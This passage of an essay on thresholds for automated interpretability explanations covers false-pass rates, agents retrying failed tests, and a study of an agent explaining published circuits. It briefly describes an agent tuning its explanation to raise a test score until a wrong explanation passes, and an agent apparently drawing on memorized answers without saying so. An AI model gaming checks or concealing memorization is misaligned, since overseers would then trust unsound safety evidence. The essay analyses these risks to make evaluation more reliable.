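A cut-off that works well for explanations from experienced researchers can therefore work badly for those from a system that generates many poor guesses. In the middle row, two thirds of accepted explanations are right, so acting on one is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong explanation is less than twice the gain from a right one.

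If 100 of 1,000 proposed explanations are right, the cut-off can accept only about 5 of the 900 wrong ones if no more than 5 percent of accepted explanations are to be wrong. Such a strict cut-off would probably also reject more of the right ones. If it accepted 60 percent of the right explanations and 0.5 percent of the wrong ones, it would accept 60 right and 4 or 5 wrong. About 7 percent of the accepted explanations would then be wrong, and the cut-off would reject 40 right explanations instead of 10.

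The pass rates here are assumptions, and wrong explanations can pass much more often in practice. For example, the two common tests that all 75 copying circuits passed reject almost no claims that a circuit is the only one for the task.

A cut-off can still help people decide which explanations to examine. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one attribution graph. Reading all 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Reading only the 135 accepted ones would take 270 hours, and people could look for the 45 mistakes among them.

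### Retrying until something passes

An agent that may revise a failed explanation and submit it again gets more chances to pass by luck. Suppose every revision of a wrong explanation is still wrong and has an independent 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that it passes at least once in k attempts is

1 − 0.95^k.

If right explanations also keep their 90 percent chance on each attempt, the 1,000 proposals from above give these results:

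| Attempts allowed | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | False share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 67% |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 78% |
| 20 | 100 | 577 | 85% |

If each wrong explanation gets ten attempts, a test that rejects 95 percent of them each time eventually accepts 40 percent. The real share could be lower, because an explanation with a serious flaw may fail every time. It could be higher if the agent sees its score and learns which changes raise it, such as switching to an ablation method that suits its circuit.

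An agent can reasonably revise its explanation after a failed test, just as researchers improve their hypotheses after a failed experiment. If failures help the agent find the right explanation, the table is too pessimistic. But a pass on the tenth attempt looks the same as a pass on the first unless someone records the number of attempts.

One safeguard is to give a control the same number of chances to succeed. When a swap failed at the default strength, Birardi and Paulo searched for a strength that worked, and they also tried several combinations of feature groups for each pair of answers. They ran a similar search with random features, which shows how much the search achieves without correct labels. Random features succeeded in 0.7 percent of swaps between US states and 7.6 percent of swaps between products, compared with 72.8 and 41.7 percent for the labeled features.

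Another safeguard is a final test that the agent can take only once, on prompts it has never seen. If the 100 right and 361 wrong explanations that passed within ten attempts took this test with the original pass rates, 90 right and about 18 wrong ones would pass, and the share of accepted explanations that are wrong would fall from 78 to 17 percent. This assumes that wrong explanations that passed the first test are no more likely than other wrong ones to pass the second. If a wrong explanation passed because the ablation method can't detect its flaw, new prompts won't expose it, so the final test should also use a different kind of intervention.

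### How well agents explain published circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues built an agent of this kind on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with published ones. They gave it a list of the components in the circuit and 20 prompts for a task. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and revised its account, using on average 14 tool calls over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped the components by function.

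The agent was tested on six published analyses of circuits with 8 to 64 attention heads. These covered indirect object identification (IOI) in two models, Greater-Than, acronyms, the colors of objects, and keeping track of which object is in which box. Another model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. The agent's explanations came fairly close to the human ones but usually didn't match them perfectly.

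These results are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. Claude did about as well when given a fixed set of experimental results to explain in a single pass. The matching was also easy on some tasks. Greater-Than has only two published descriptions, so picking one at random would be right half the time. Haklay and colleagues point out that comparing final answers gives the agent no credit for investigating more carefully.

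Some of the published explanations were incomplete. Besides the "previous-token head" that usually attends elsewhere, Haklay and colleagues found several heads in the box-tracking circuit that didn't consistently fetch the right object, as their published role says they should. An agent that described such a head correctly could lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

The agent may also have memorized some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. Memorization would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper's. For the box-tracking task, Claude showed no direct recall but could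 still guess an algorithm much like the published one.

To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the IOI task with scrambled versions of the same results. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70 percent, then dropped substantially. Memory alone therefore can't explain Claude's performance. But when less of the data was scrambled, Claude might have recovered the pattern from the data or filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

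### Why agreement with a published circuit is a poor yardstick

Even without memorization, this comparison could not test whether a circuit is complete, because the agent received the list of components and only had to explain them. A component missing from the list would not lower the agent's score. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the list had 18 heads in six groups, whereas the circuit that Wang and colleagues published has 26. The eight missing heads are probably the backup heads, since the published circuit has eight of those, and the backup heads are what made completeness hard to establish.

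Asking an agent to find the components itself would not solve the problem if its answer were still graded against the published IOI circuit. An agent that reproduced that circuit with all its omissions would get a perfect score, while one that discovered the object-reading heads Zhang and colleagues found outside it would seem to have made a mistake.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score a grouping of attention heads without comparing it to a published one. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's output changes. Heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The score runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for better-separated groups. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18.

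This measure can reveal bad groupings, but it doesn't test whether heads are missing or whether the descriptions are right, since swapping the labels of two groups would leave the score unchanged. The agent's results also varied a great deal between runs. On the acronym task, its groupings averaged −0.02, but the best one scored 0.30, well above the published grouping's 0.16. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose the most coherent of several runs. That is a sensible way to pick a candidate, but choosing the highest score means that score overstates the candidate's quality, so the candidate needs a new test.

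### Three positions on thresholds

The best argument for one fixed threshold is that if everyone has to reach, say, 85 percent on the same test, nobody can choose a lower standard after seeing a disappointing result. Researchers can also use a fixed threshold to assess thousands of explanations without debating each one. Even an arbitrary number can serve both purposes, as long as researchers set it in advance.

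But the same pass mark means different things under different metrics. As the example with two answers showed, a circuit can pass on one metric and recover only 58 percent on another. A fixed mark also sets the same standard for explaining how a model completes an acronym and why it refuses a request, although a wrong explanation of the refusal could do more harm. It gives researchers a reason to tune their circuits until they pass, which makes the score less informative. A fixed mark is therefore defensible for screening within one standardized test, but a poor basis for safety decisions.

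The opposite position is to report a profile of scores without a pass mark, which preserves information that a verdict hides. For example, Birardi and Paulo's automated diagram and the human-made one did almost equally well in the swaps, but a reader who saw only that the first passed a graph-score threshold and the second failed would not know this. To report the effect of pruning, Parekh suggests giving each edge the share of settings under which it survives, so that readers can see which parts of the explanation depend on an arbitrary choice.

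The main weakness of a profile is that its users still have to make a binary decision. A developer has to release the model or hold it back, and an automated system has to keep an explanation or discard it. Without an explicit rule, each user applies a private cut-off or emphasizes the most favorable score. Parekh's own scheme brings back two thresholds, since it labels edges "core" if they survive every setting and "noise" if they survive fewer than half. These thresholds don't guarantee causal importance. In one analysis, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

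If the threshold varies with the claim, the evidence required can depend on the decision it will inform. A partial circuit can be enough to justify an experiment that will soon expose any mistake, while removing a safeguard can require much more. A claim of absence can require evidence about the unexplained part, such as a bound, instead of a higher average. Barez and colleagues' call for empirical calibration fits this approach, because calibration shows how often explanations with a given score support a particular kind of claim.

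This flexibility is also the position's main weakness. Researchers whose circuit misses the standard for one claim can switch to a weaker claim, and a company can understate the consequences of an error. The error rates needed to calculate a threshold are also mostly unknown, so a threshold based on the consequences of errors may look more precise than it is.

A varying threshold is still the best of the three if researchers state the claim, the test and the pass mark before they see the results. They should also publish the full profile, including failed attempts, so that others can apply a stricter standard. If nobody can estimate how often wrong explanations pass, researchers can use the score to help choose what to investigate next, but they shouldn't use it to decide whether a model is safe.
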